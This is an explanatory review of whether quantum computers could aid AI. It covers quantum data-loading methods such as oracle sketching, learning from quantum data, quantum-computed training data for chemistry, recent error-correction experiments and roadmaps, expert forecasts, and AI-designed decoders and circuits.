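Another approach, the quantum kernel method, uses the quantum computer only to measure how similar two examples are and leaves the training to an ordinary computer. This avoids training a quantum circuit, but a million examples form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and measuring each pair takes many runs. In large circuits, the quantum states for different examples can also differ so much that nearly every measured similarity is close to zero.

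Tomašev and colleagues are optimistic about the long term because a quantum computer can run any ordinary neural network as a reversible computation. Developers could start with a network that already works, add some quantum gates that initially do nothing, and train the combination. In principle, the combined network should be at least as capable as the original, but it would run extremely slowly. The quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined completes 10,500 16-bit multiplications a second. Kimi K2.6 needs up to about 2 × 10¹¹ multiplications per token, which would take that computer about seven months.

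### Reading a large dataset with a small machine

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, propose quantum oracle sketching, a way to look up data in superposition without storing them in QRAM. The computer receives random samples of the data one at a time. It uses each sample to make a small change to its quantum state, then discards the sample. Together, the changes have almost the same effect as a lookup in the full dataset.

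For example, suppose a table has four entries, each labelled 0 or 1, and the algorithm needs to reverse the sign of the amplitude for every entry labelled 1. Grover's algorithm begins each round with such a step. Amplitudes are complex numbers, so the computer can reverse a sign gradually by rotating the amplitude through 180° in the complex plane. Suppose it takes 400 random samples and, for each one labelled 1, rotates that entry's amplitude by 1.8°. Each entry turns up about 100 times, so the amplitudes of entries labelled 1 rotate by about 180° and the others don't change. The number of times an entry turns up is typically off by about 9, so the rotation is off by about 16°. Using more samples and smaller rotations reduces the error.

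Random changes normally ruin a quantum state. With N entries and M samples, general random rotations would produce an error of about N²/M, and the method would need too many samples to have any advantage. In the sketching method, each sample rotates only its own entry, so errors in different entries do not compound and the total error is about N/M.

A quantum algorithm usually needs several lookups. To make Q of them with a total error of ε, the computer has to limit the error in each to ε/Q, which takes about NQ/ε samples per lookup. The total is therefore

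M ≈ Q × NQ/ε = NQ²/ε.

Zhao and colleagues proved that the growth with Q² is unavoidable when a computer builds its lookups from random samples.

### What the theorems prove

The main theorems cover three tasks: solving sparse linear equations, sorting items into two classes with a linear rule, and dimension reduction, which summarises each item by its position along the main pattern in the data. Each task needs a number of qubits that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and a number of samples roughly proportional to the size of the dataset. An ordinary computer given the same number of samples cannot do every such task unless its memory grows almost in proportion to the problem's size. If the data change over time while the underlying rule stays the same, an ordinary computer with too little memory would need vastly more samples.

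The proof is based on how much information a computer can carry forward. Suppose every useful fact is spread across successive blocks of N samples, so the computer has to remember something about one block until the next arrives. With S bits of memory, it can carry at most S bits between blocks, or about S × M/N bits over M samples. If it needs Q_C bits in total, then

S × M/N ≥ Q_C.

The quantum computer uses about NQ² samples. An ordinary computer with that many samples needs at least Q_C/Q² bits of memory. For a search with Grover's algorithm, Q_C is about N and Q is about √N, so the minimum is about one bit and the quantum computer has no proven memory advantage. But for some problems, Q stays constant while Q_C grows almost as fast as N, so an ordinary computer needs almost N bits.

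This argument assumes nothing about the ordinary computer's speed, so it would hold even if someone discovered how to simulate quantum computers efficiently. Faster ordinary algorithms removed the advantage of many earlier proposals (a process called dequantisation), but they could not remove this one. The advantage does depend on the ordinary computer having limited memory, because the theorems no longer apply if it can store the whole dataset.

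Nobody can recover more than n bits from n qubits, so the quantum computer does not hold a readable copy of the data. The user can only ask a limited question, such as whether a new film review is positive. The computer can classify another review by repeating the procedure with new samples. Alternatively, it can make many randomised measurements and use the results to build a small ordinary model that classifies new reviews without a quantum computer.

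### Film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues estimated the memory savings for real data, including film reviews from IMDb and measurements of gene activity in about 68,000 blood cells. For the reviews, they used a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. For the cells, they also tested dimension reduction, which gives each cell a single number that can help biologists tell cell types apart.

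They estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 60 logical qubits could match the results of much larger ordinary systems. If each logical qubit and each stored number counts as one unit of memory, the quantum computer would need about a millionth as much memory as methods that store the dataset, and about a ten-thousandth as much as the ordinary methods they tested that read the data as a stream.

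For classification, the number of logical qubits is

2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 3,

where N is the number of items, D is the number of features (such as different words), and s is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of the data table. The brackets mean rounding up. With a million reviews, a million features and s = 1,000, the result is 44 + 10 + 3 = 57 qubits. An ordinary streaming method would store a million weights. Doubling the number of reviews and features adds only two qubits, while the streaming method needs twice as much memory.

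Nobody has run the full quantum algorithm on these datasets, even in simulation, because circuits with about 60 qubits and so many operations are too large to simulate. Zhao and colleagues proved that the algorithm reaches the same solution as an ordinary method, so they calculated that solution on an ordinary computer instead. They did simulate the sketching step on artificial data, where the error fell as predicted.

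The theorems about ordinary memory do not apply directly to the film reviews either, because their proof uses specially constructed datasets. For the reviews, the evidence is a comparison with general-purpose streaming methods. Some of these concentrate their memory on the most informative words, which raised accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at intermediate memory sizes. They still needed orders of magnitude more memory to match the quantum method. Methods designed for a particular dataset might do better, but Zhao and colleagues left those to future work.

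### Less memory, but decades of reading

Suppose a table has a million entries and an algorithm needs 100 lookups with a total error of 1%. Ignoring constant factors, the quantum computer needs

10⁶ × 100² / 0.01 = 10¹² samples.

At a millisecond each, they would take 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years. A millisecond would be fast for the early error-corrected machine that Babbush and colleagues assumed. One Toffoli gate takes 170 microseconds on that machine, and selecting one entry out of a million takes roughly 20 gates, or about 3 milliseconds.

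All this would save very little memory. A million 4-byte numbers take up 4 megabytes, and the ordinary processors that correct the quantum computer's errors would contain far more memory than that. More data would increase the saving, but also the reading time. Reading a dataset with a trillion entries would take the same 30 years, even if the computer needed only one sample for each entry. An ordinary computer could store a trillion 4-byte numbers on a single hard drive.

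Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory takes a similar number of steps and may be faster in practice, because each step takes less time. They suggest that a quantum computer could apply many of the small rotations in parallel, which might greatly shorten the running time, but they leave the design of such a machine to future work. Several of them work for Google or the quantum computing company Oratomic, so they have a commercial interest in finding uses for quantum computers.

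In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao claims that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary computer built from every atom in the observable universe, but only with a dataset and a processing time on the scale of the universe.

The same article proposes a more realistic use at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The collider produces petabytes of data an hour, and researchers keep perhaps one event in 100,000 because they cannot store the rest. However, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second. A quantum computer that takes a millisecond per sample could process at most one crossing in 40,000, so it would also miss almost all the data. It would need to be much faster, or work alongside thousands of others, before its small memory became useful.

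*Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (Markidis, 2026) identifies a further obstacle, which is that the quantum state has to survive while the computer waits for and processes every sample. New samples also have to control a computation that is already running, but cloud quantum computers usually accept a complete program and return the results afterwards. Markidis therefore tested a version that prepares the circuits in advance, using it to find related DNA sequences based on how often short strings of letters occur in them. It needed relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too deep for current machines. Preparing them in advance also means storing a summary of the data and a long program on an ordinary computer, so the proven memory advantage no longer applies.

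Tomašev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original paper, warn that the time it takes to load data may remain a barrier "even in the future". According to the Russian news site Rambler, Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University sees possible uses for quantum computers in large experiments such as the collider, but cautions that many AI tasks could not move to them from data centres.

Large language models are a poor fit because they depend on many nonlinear layers, while the theorems cover only linear methods. According to Quantum Frontiers, the results do not yet imply any immediate use for such models. Tomašev and colleagues imagine attaching a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits to a language model to record everything the model reads. Users could ask the module only certain questions, and only a limited number of times. The module would not speed up text generation.

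### Data that are already quantum

A quantum computer has a clearer advantage when the data arrive as quantum states, for example from a quantum sensor or another quantum computer. Measuring such a state gives ordinary data but destroys most of the information in it. A quantum computer can process the state first and then make the measurement that best answers the question. Theorists have proved that, for some tasks, this takes exponentially fewer copies of the state than measuring first and analysing the results on an ordinary computer, however powerful.

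Danaci, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied one such task in *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits*. Each input is an n-qubit state whose 2ⁿ amplitudes all have the same size, but a hidden function makes some positive and some negative. A secret pattern sorts the amplitudes into pairs. The learner must pick out a pair and report whether its two signs are the same.

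A quantum computer can learn the pattern from training examples. It then uses a short circuit ending in a Hadamard gate to make the two amplitudes in each pair interfere, so the measurement shows whether their signs are the same. Without noise, a single copy of the state is enough to get a correct answer for a random pair. A learner that must choose its measurements before knowing the pattern can't do this. With 40 qubits there are about 5.5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and general-purpose measurements reveal very little about any particular one.

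Noise makes the quantum method less accurate. With 40 qubits and a pattern that involves all of them, the formulas from Danaci and colleagues give the accuracies below for different types of input noise. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Type of noise | 1% noise per qubit | 5% noise per qubit |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation (qubits lose energy and fall from 1 to 0) | 91% | 68% |
| Depolarising (random errors of every type) | 79% | 53% |
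| Dephasing (amplitudes lose their relative signs) | 72% | 51% |

These figures assume a perfect quantum computer, so errors in its gates and measurements would reduce them further. But noise also affects the learner who measures first. Danaci and colleagues estimate that with 30 to 40 noisy qubits, that learner would need months or years of measurements, at a microsecond each, to match the quantum computer's accuracy. A year of measurements would use about 3 × 10¹³ copies of the state.

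This is evidence that a learning advantage could appear on machines without error correction, but it comes from simulations of circuits with up to 22 qubits, extrapolated to larger ones, rather than from an experiment. Danaci and colleagues also describe the problem as contrived, and chose it because theorists had already proved an advantage for it.

The main obstacle to using this advantage is a lack of suitable data. Text, photographs and medical records are already ordinary data, so a quantum computer cannot recover anything that earlier measurements destroyed. Most quantum sensors in use today rely on single particles or groups of particles that behave independently, but the largest known advantages require states of many qubits. Engineers would also have to transfer those states from the sensor to the computer without damaging them.

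### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Tomašev and colleagues suspect that quantum computers will first make a practical difference to AI by producing training data. A quantum computer would calculate the properties of selected molecules or materials, and an ordinary neural network would learn to predict those properties for others. This largely avoids the problems of loading data and reading out results, because a short list of atoms and their positions describes a molecule, and the answer may be a single number, such as its energy.

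Researchers would still need the neural network because there are far too many molecules to calculate individually. *Position* (Sargsyan and Hsu, 2026) cites estimates of 10³³ to 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules. Networks can cover a large part of this range with only 10⁶ to 10⁷ weights because chemistry has regularities they can learn. For instance, an atom's behaviour depends mostly on its near neighbours, and small changes in position usually cause small changes in energy.

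Suppose a quantum computer takes an hour to calculate the energy and forces for one arrangement of atoms. A hundred such machines could produce almost 900,000 results in a year, comparable to the databases of 10⁵ to 10⁶ arrangements that researchers now use for training. But simulating one nanosecond of a molecule's motion, in steps of a millionth of a nanosecond, requires calculating the forces a million times in sequence. That would take one quantum computer 114 years, while a trained network that needed 10 milliseconds per step would finish in less than three hours.

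Theory also supports this division of labour. Tomašev and colleagues describe proofs that ordinary models can solve some quantum problems efficiently if they have suitable training data, even though researchers believe that simulating the same systems directly takes exponentially long. Data don't help with every problem, and factoring probably remains hard because knowing the factors of some large numbers is little help in finding the factors of another.

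### How much has ordinary AI already done?

Researchers already train neural networks on data from ordinary quantum chemistry calculations. Sargsyan and Hsu argue that machine learning should now be the main way to develop new approximations in quantum chemistry, with traditional methods supplying reference data. Chemists have designed more than 400 versions of density functional theory without settling on a generally accurate one. A 2017 study of 128 versions found that predictions of energy kept improving in newer versions, but predictions of where the electrons are had been getting worse since about 2000.

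CCSD(T), the more accurate traditional method that chemists call the "gold standard", takes time proportional to the seventh power of a molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by 2⁷ = 128. CCSD(T) is also unreliable for strongly correlated molecules, including many that contain transition metals. A network trained on faulty reference data will learn the faults, so quantum computers could help most with these molecules.

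Ordinary AI can sometimes learn without reference calculations. One type of network, a neural quantum state, represents the quantum state of the electrons directly. The average energy of any state is never lower than the true ground-state energy, so researchers can train the network by minimizing the energy of the state it represents. This needs no examples from a quantum computer, but Tomašev and colleagues say that training such networks remains very difficult for large, strongly correlated systems.

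Experiments are another source of data. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, learned from structures that biologists had measured, and its accuracy was comparable to that of experiments. Sargsyan and Hsu present it as a precedent for chemistry because a network with about 93 million weights solved in practice a problem that is intractable in general. The comparison is imperfect because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures, while accurate measurements are scarce for many of the materials that chemists find hardest to simulate.

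Sargsyan and Hsu note that some ground states are probably too hard even for an error-corrected quantum computer. Such a machine would therefore be most useful for molecules that it can handle and ordinary methods cannot. A few thousand reliable results for these molecules could improve a network more than another million from density functional theory, because they would correct errors that recur in the existing data.

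## How soon will large quantum computers exist?

IBM and the quantum computing company Quantinuum both plan to build error-corrected machines with hundreds of logical qubits by 2029. Experts surveyed in 2025 were more cautious, and put the chance that a machine will be able to break a 2,048-bit RSA key within ten years at 28–49%. The best recent evidence that the companies' plans are achievable is an October 2026 experiment in which a stored logical qubit failed only about five times per million correction cycles. But computing with logical qubits is harder than storing them, and no planned machine could perform close to the number of operations needed to train a neural network.

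### How unreliable qubits make a reliable one

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability p, the vote fails only when at least two flip, which has a probability of about 3p². With p = 1%, that is 0.03%. Qubits need a different method, because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, and reading the qubits to compare them would destroy the superposition.

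Quantum error correction spreads one qubit's state over several physical qubits. In the simplest code, three qubits share the state a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. Using helper qubits, the computer checks whether the first two agree and whether the last two agree. If the first qubit has flipped, only the first check shows a mismatch, but if the middle one has flipped, both do. The checks locate the error but reveal nothing about a or b, so the superposition survives. Qubits can also have phase errors, which reverse the sign of an amplitude, and practical codes detect these with a second set of checks. The computer repeats all the checks in every correction cycle, and an ordinary processor, called the decoder, works out which errors most likely caused the mismatches.

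The distance of a code, d, is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the logical qubit without causing a mismatch. With an odd distance, the decoder can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, so a failure takes at least (d + 1)/2. The logical error rate is therefore roughly proportional to

(p/p_th)^((d + 1)/2),

where p is the error rate of the physical operations and p_th is the threshold. Above the threshold, a larger code makes matters worse, because the extra qubits and checks introduce more errors than they correct. Below it, every increase of two in the distance divides the logical error rate by p_th/p, the suppression factor. If the threshold is 1% and physical operations fail 0.5% of the time, six such steps reduce logical errors 64-fold. If they fail 0.1% of the time, the same six steps reduce logical errors a million-fold.

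The best-studied design is the surface code, which arranges the qubits in a grid. Simulations in *Fault-tolerant thresholds for quantum error correction with the surface code* (2013) put its error threshold between about 0.5% and 1.1% per gate, depending on the assumptions.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Google reported below-threshold surface codes on Willow, its superconducting chip, in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). Each step in distance reduced the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest code had distance 7, used 101 qubits and failed in 0.143% of cycles. Since a cycle took 1.1 microseconds, the logical qubit lasted just under a millisecond on average. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports a lower error rate for Willow, 772 errors per million cycles.

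A Harvard group worked with neutral atoms, which it could rearrange during a computation. *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) describes experiments with up to 448 atoms that combined below-threshold error correction with the other building blocks of a general-purpose machine. These included logical operations that keep errors from spreading and a way to remove physical errors during long computations. The group tested them on a small scale and did not run a large algorithm.

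Companies often report how many logical qubits they have, but the term has no fixed meaning. *Scalable logical qubits* (2026) suggests asking whether a logical qubit makes fewer errors than its physical qubits, and whether adding more physical qubits would reduce the errors further. The count for Quantinuum's Helios computer, which uses 98 charged barium atoms as physical qubits, depends on how strongly the logical qubits are protected against errors. Jacobs, in *Quantinuum unveils Helios, claims a massive leap toward practical quantum computing*, reports that it provided 48 logical qubits. The same machine has room for only one logical qubit with the strongest protection that Quantinuum has published.

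Some of the largest counts of logical qubits come from machines that detect errors without correcting them. When such a machine finds an error, it discards the run and starts again. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) points out that QuEra, a company that builds neutral-atom computers, used this method when it demonstrated 48 logical qubits with up to 280 atoms.

In July 2026 IBM (2026) announced that it and the University of Chicago had performed a "classically intractable" computation with 70 logical qubits. Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, soon simulated it in about 159 hours of computing time on H100 chips. All three then became co-authors of the revised paper, *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (Martiel, Chung and colleagues, 2026). The revised experiment has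 64 logical qubits encoded in 76 physical ones, and connects them in a ring instead of a line, which removes the shortcut the simulation used. Manabe and colleagues say their method appears unable to simulate it in practice.

Error detection made the gates about ten times as reliable, but the computer could keep only 4 in every 10,000 runs. It collected 1,389 usable samples in 14.5 minutes. If the circuit had twice as many gates with the same error rates, the fraction kept would be roughly squared, and collecting the same number of samples would take about 26 days. Martiel and colleagues acknowledge that detection alone cannot scale indefinitely.

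The October 2026 result from Helios used error correction. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026), Quantinuum's researchers stored a logical qubit for 20 cycles, read it out, and counted how often it had changed. They used a colour code, a relative of the surface code that makes some logical operations easier.

| Distance | Data qubits | Qubits including helpers | Runs | Failures | Errors per cycle |
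|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 19 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 37 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A line fitted through the three results gives a suppression factor of 12. The factors for the individual steps were about 14 and 8, but the difference could be chance because there were only three failures at distance 7. The true error rate at distance 7 is probably between 3 and 9 per million cycles.

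Part of the improvement came from correcting leakage, in which an ion leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1 for one of six others. Gates that involve a leaked ion spread errors to its neighbours. Lavasani and colleagues used laser pulses to return leaked ions to the two qubit states, which reduced logical errors fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

### Storing a qubit and computing with it

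The figure of five errors per million applies to memory. To test computation, Lavasani and colleagues ran long random sequences of operations on two logical qubits. At distance 5, they measured 7 × 10⁻⁵ errors per operation, about 14 times the best memory figure. Much of that difference comes from the smaller code, which they used because Helios has too few qubits for two blocks of distance 7. At distance 5, stored qubits had 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ errors per cycle, about half the rate per operation.

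Error correction improved the operations. The distance-3 code lowered the error rate only slightly, from 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ per operation without encoding to 7 × 10⁻⁴, while the distance-5 code lowered the unencoded rate by a factor of about 13. The suppression factor, which is the ratio of the distance-3 error rate to the distance-5 error rate, was about 9, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 17.

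All these operations were Clifford gates, a limited set that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. A useful quantum algorithm also needs gates outside this set, usually T gates, which consume specially prepared states called magic states. Lavasani and colleagues say they still need to demonstrate below-threshold preparation of these states for the colour code. According to Quantinuum's *Fidelity First in the Quantum Race* (2026), Google published a method for preparing magic states on Willow in the same month.

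The decoder also has to keep up with the computation. Lavasani and colleagues decoded their measurements after the experiment, which is good enough for testing a memory. In a real algorithm, the result of decoding one T gate determines what the computer does next, so a slow decoder would delay the whole computation. Google decoded its distance-5 code in real time with a delay of 63 microseconds, but decoded its main distance-7 results afterwards. Quantinuum has corrected errors during a computation on an older machine, with a distance-3 code and up to 30 qubits. Nobody has yet combined large codes, magic states and real-time decoding in one long computation.

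### Would 30,000 qubits be enough?

Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion (10⁻¹²), The Vanguard USA (2026) reports. The published results allow a check. Errors have to fall from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², a factor of five million. With a suppression factor of 12, this takes

ln(5 × 10⁶) / ln 12 ≈ 6.2 steps.

Six steps up from distance 7 give distance 19, and seven give distance 21. A colour code of distance d has (3d² + 1)/4 data qubits, which is 271 at distance 19 and 331 at distance 21. A hundred logical qubits would then need between 27,100 and 33,100 data qubits, which agrees well with the projection.

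But this counts only the data qubits. In the experiments, each block had almost as many helper qubits as data qubits, which would bring the total to between 54,000 and 66,000. Several blocks could share helpers, since ions can move around the machine, but the blocks would have to take turns, making each cycle longer. The estimate also leaves out the qubits needed to prepare magic states.

The suppression factor matters even more, as the same calculation with other measured values shows:

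| Suppression factor per step | Distance needed | Data qubits for 100 logical qubits | Including helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (Helios, fitted to all three codes) | 19–21 | 27,000–33,000 | 54,000–66,000 |
| 7.6 (Helios, from distance 5 to 7 only) | 23 | 40,000 | 79,000 |
| 2.14 (Willow, surface code) | 63 | 400,000 | 790,000 |

Quantinuum's projection assumes that the suppression factor stays the same for six or seven more steps, although the experiment covered only two. It also assumes that physical qubits will remain as reliable in a machine hundreds of times larger than Helios, and that no rare event will damage many qubits at once. The formula for logical errors treats physical errors as mostly independent, and a larger code gives little protection against such events.

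In tests of a simpler code on Willow, with distances up to 29, Google found that errors affecting many qubits together occurred about once an hour, or once in 3 × 10⁹ cycles. At that rate, they alone would cause more than 300 times as many errors as Quantinuum's target allows. Lavasani and colleagues found no sign of errors that persisted beyond neighbouring cycles, but their distance-7 test lasted only 580,000 cycles in total, too few to reveal errors this rare.

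Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved in the work, gave a looser estimate in the company's announcement (Quantinuum (2026)), saying that a larger version could become reliable enough for useful computation with "less than a million physical qubits". That limit is high enough to allow for the helpers, the magic states and a lower suppression factor.

### What the companies plan

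The table lists some of the main roadmaps. IBM and IonQ, which also builds trapped-ion machines, published theirs in June 2025. IonQ gives error rates instead of operation counts, so its figures in the last column are one divided by the planned error rate.

| Company and system | Year | Logical qubits | Operations before an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | 2027 | 800 | about 10⁷ |
| IBM Starling | 2029 | 200 | 10⁸ |
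| Quantinuum Apollo | 2029 | hundreds | no figure in its 2026 announcement |
| IonQ | 2030 | 40,000–80,000 | about 10¹² |
| IBM Blue Jay | 2033 | 2,000 | 10⁹ |

IonQ plans the steepest increase in qubits. S&P Global (2026) reports that the company currently targets more than 256 physical qubits and plans to reach 10,000 in 2027.

Jacobs reports that Quantinuum plans for Apollo to have thousands of physical qubits and hundreds of logical ones, or a few tens of physical qubits per logical qubit. That is about enough for a distance-5 colour code, which on Helios made an error every 14,000 operations. To make fewer errors with so few qubits, Apollo will need more reliable ions or a more efficient code.

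Quantinuum has tested a more compact code, called Helix. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, measured 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ errors per logical qubit per cycle with a small version. A larger version, with ten data qubits per logical qubit, reduced this 4.5-fold to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Discarding the 0.4% of runs with the lowest decoder confidence lowered it to about 9 × 10⁻⁶, although that estimate is very uncertain. The error rate without discarding runs would have to fall roughly another 5,000-fold to allow the 10⁸ operations that IBM plans for Starling.

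### What independent experts expect

In the longest-running survey, experts estimate when a quantum computer will be able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. The 2025 edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, collected answers from 26 experts. They put the chance at 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. The experts choose ranges of probability, so the lower figure in each pair is the average of the bottoms of those ranges and the higher figure is the average of the tops.

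The higher ten-year figure has risen in each recent survey. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* gives 27% for 2022 and 31% for 2023, and its *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* gives 34% for 2024 (Mosca and Piani, 2024). In his review of the 2025 report, the security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026) warns that a few people could move the average noticeably, because the sample is small and the middle range runs from 30% to 70%. Moving one of the 26 experts from the range below into the middle one adds about 1.5 percentage points to the higher figure. It would take about ten such moves to explain the whole 15-point rise since 2024, although the number of respondents also fell from 32 to 26.

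Ivezic's stronger criticism is that the survey was out of date when it appeared. In 2019 the leading estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits. In May 2025 Google researcher Craig Gidney reduced it to less than a million, and early in 2026 another design needed fewer than 100,000 under aggressive assumptions. Better algorithms and error-correcting codes have therefore brought the breaking of encryption closer even without better hardware. Shaw expects 256-bit elliptic-curve keys to become vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048 (*Q Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface Executive Summary*).

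In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor and colleagues (2026) measured the largest standard circuits that different machines can run successfully. Quantinuum, whose machines did well in this test, says the researchers estimate that breaking RSA-2048 in five days would take about 100,000 times the capacity of today's processors. Reaching that capacity in ten years would require growth of about 3.2-fold every year. Growth might come in sudden jumps, because error correction adds little capacity until a machine has enough good qubits, and a lot after that.

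Businesses are more optimistic. S&P Global found that 35.8% of IT leaders expect quantum computing to produce material business value within one to three years. Few of them build quantum computers, and their expectations are much closer to the companies' roadmaps than to the survey of experts.

### Sceptics and earlier forecasts

Some critics have doubted that large quantum computers are possible at all. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov argued in 2018 that a machine with 1,000 qubits would have about 10³⁰⁰ continuously varying amplitudes, which nobody could control. Error correction overcomes much of this objection because it does not require engineers to control each amplitude. When the computer checks for errors, the measurement turns a slight unwanted rotation of a qubit into either no error or a complete flip, which the decoder can correct.

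The mathematician Gil Kalai has argued for many years that noise in quantum devices will always be too high for good error correction. The results from Willow and Helios are strong evidence against that claim for small codes. They do not rule out correlated noise that appears only in much larger machines, and the hourly events on Willow are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

Other researchers accept the principle but question how much the new results show. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech, quoted in The Vanguard USA, called the Helios experiment impressive but said it is not yet clear whether error rates will stay as low in more complex operations. Thomas Wong of Creighton University noted that known useful applications need on the order of 100 logical qubits, which is roughly the number of physical qubits in Helios.

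Past forecasts have a mixed record. IBM delivered the chip with over 1,000 qubits that it had promised for 2023. In 2022 it planned a system with more than 4,000 qubits for 2025, but it then prioritized improving qubits over adding more. Its 2026 experiment with the University of Chicago used 76 qubits. Early in 2024 QuEra set a target of 100 logical qubits for 2026. In August 2026, S&P Global still described the company as racing toward "early logical qubit milestones".

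The experts' forecasts have also fluctuated. Ivezic notes that experts surveyed from 2019 to 2021 gave a higher chance of a code-breaking machine by the mid-2030s than those surveyed in 2025. Expectations fell in 2022 and 2023 and have since partly recovered. Companies have met some targets for the number of physical qubits, but this is weak support for the 2029 dates because targets for reliable logical qubits are newer and harder.

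### From a million operations to 10¹⁷

A megaquop machine is a quantum computer that can run a million operations without an error. Lavasani and colleagues say their results approach the error rates it needs. Such a machine seems plausible by about 2030. It might be useful for simulating quantum systems, since the first practical advantages may need between a million and a billion operations.

Training a neural network would take far more. In the estimate by Wolf and colleagues, even the easiest crossover came after about 10⁹ seconds, with gates that take 10 nanoseconds each. If the gates run one after another, that is

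10⁹ / 10⁻⁸ = 10¹⁷ gates,

or 100 billion times as many as a megaquop machine could run. Even IBM's plan for 2033 falls short by a factor of 100 million.

Reducing errors may be the easier part of closing this gap. To run 10¹⁷ gates with a good chance of success, the error rate per gate would have to be about 10⁻¹⁸. If Helios's suppression factor of 12 held down to that rate, a colour code of distance 31 would be enough, with 721 data qubits for each logical qubit. That is only two to three times as many as Quantinuum's target error rate of 10⁻¹² would require.

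Larger codes do not make gates faster. Judging by the decoding speeds Lavasani and colleagues report, a correction cycle on Helios takes several milliseconds. At one gate every 5 milliseconds, a million gates would take 83 minutes, but 10¹⁷ gates would take about 16 million years. At one gate per correction cycle on Willow, 10¹⁷ gates would take about 3,500 years. Finishing them in even 30 years would require each gate to take 10 nanoseconds, about a hundredth of the time Willow needs for one correction cycle.

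## Will AI bring this hardware sooner?

AI will probably bring large quantum computers and better chips forward by a few years. It could bring molecular manufacturing forward by more, but that is much less certain. So far, AI has most clearly helped with designing quantum circuits. In 2026, researchers using language models reduced one measure of the resources needed to break a 2,048-bit RSA key by a factor of about three. AI has done less to speed up physical work such as building qubits, equipping chip factories and testing chemical reactions, and that work limits how early the hardware can arrive.

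### Decoders that learn

Tomašev and colleagues explain why neural networks make good decoders, the programs that work out which errors occurred in a quantum computer. Finding the exact best correction takes too long for large codes, and errors in real qubits are related in ways that standard decoders ignore. A network can learn these relationships from the machine's measurements.

Google DeepMind tested its AlphaQubit network in 2024 on data from a Google chip. It made 6% fewer errors than the most accurate conventional decoder, which was too slow to use in practice, and 30% fewer than a fast one. AlphaQubit 2 also handles larger codes and colour codes, and takes less than a microsecond per cycle, fast enough to keep up with Google's Willow chip. A more recent network made up to 17 times fewer errors than existing decoders and ran thousands of times faster, according to Harvard Gazette's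 *Harvard-led team receives $12 million in federal funds to advance quantum computing* (2026).

Even a 17-fold reduction in errors would shrink a machine only modestly. On Helios, each step up in the colour code's distance divides errors by about 12, so a decoder that divided them by 17 would save roughly one step. Dropping one step, from distance 19 to 17, cuts the data qubits per logical qubit by a fifth, from 271 to 217. Tomašev and colleagues expect a larger benefit from codes that engineers now avoid because nobody has a fast, accurate decoder for them. Some of these codes need far fewer physical qubits, but the reviewers label this benefit speculative.

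In December 2026 Quantinuum (2026) announced that graphics processors had decoded errors in real time during a computation on Helios. At seven points the decoder's result determined the next operation, so the computation could follow 128 paths. In a separate test, decoding reduced errors from 10.79% to 0.719% per layer of operations, which still leaves an error about every 139 layers. The experiment shows that AI chips can help run a quantum computer, but it isn't evidence that AI itself can, because Quantinuum doesn't describe the decoder as a neural network.

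### Circuits designed by language models

Language models improve fastest at tasks where a program can check their work. No ordinary computer can check most quantum circuits with more than about 40 qubits. But Khattar, Rubin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* that the parts of many quantum algorithms that need the most computing resources are arithmetic. The gates in these parts turn each string of bits into one other string, with at most a change of phase. An ordinary computer can follow one string at a time through such a circuit, however many qubits it has.

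If a circuit fails on a fraction ε of its inputs, the chance that it passes N random tests is

(1 − ε)^N.

A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs has about a 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵ chance of passing 10,240 tests. Khattar and colleagues at Google ran ten times as many tests on a circuit in 150 seconds on one processor core. Researchers used to spend months optimising a single part of an algorithm by hand.

Google's researchers had already released a test program of this kind in March 2026, with an estimate of the resources needed to break elliptic-curve encryption. They kept the circuits secret for security reasons. Other people built a public competition around the test program, and more than 100 participants, most with no background in quantum computing, used AI agents to cut the number of Toffoli gates roughly in half.

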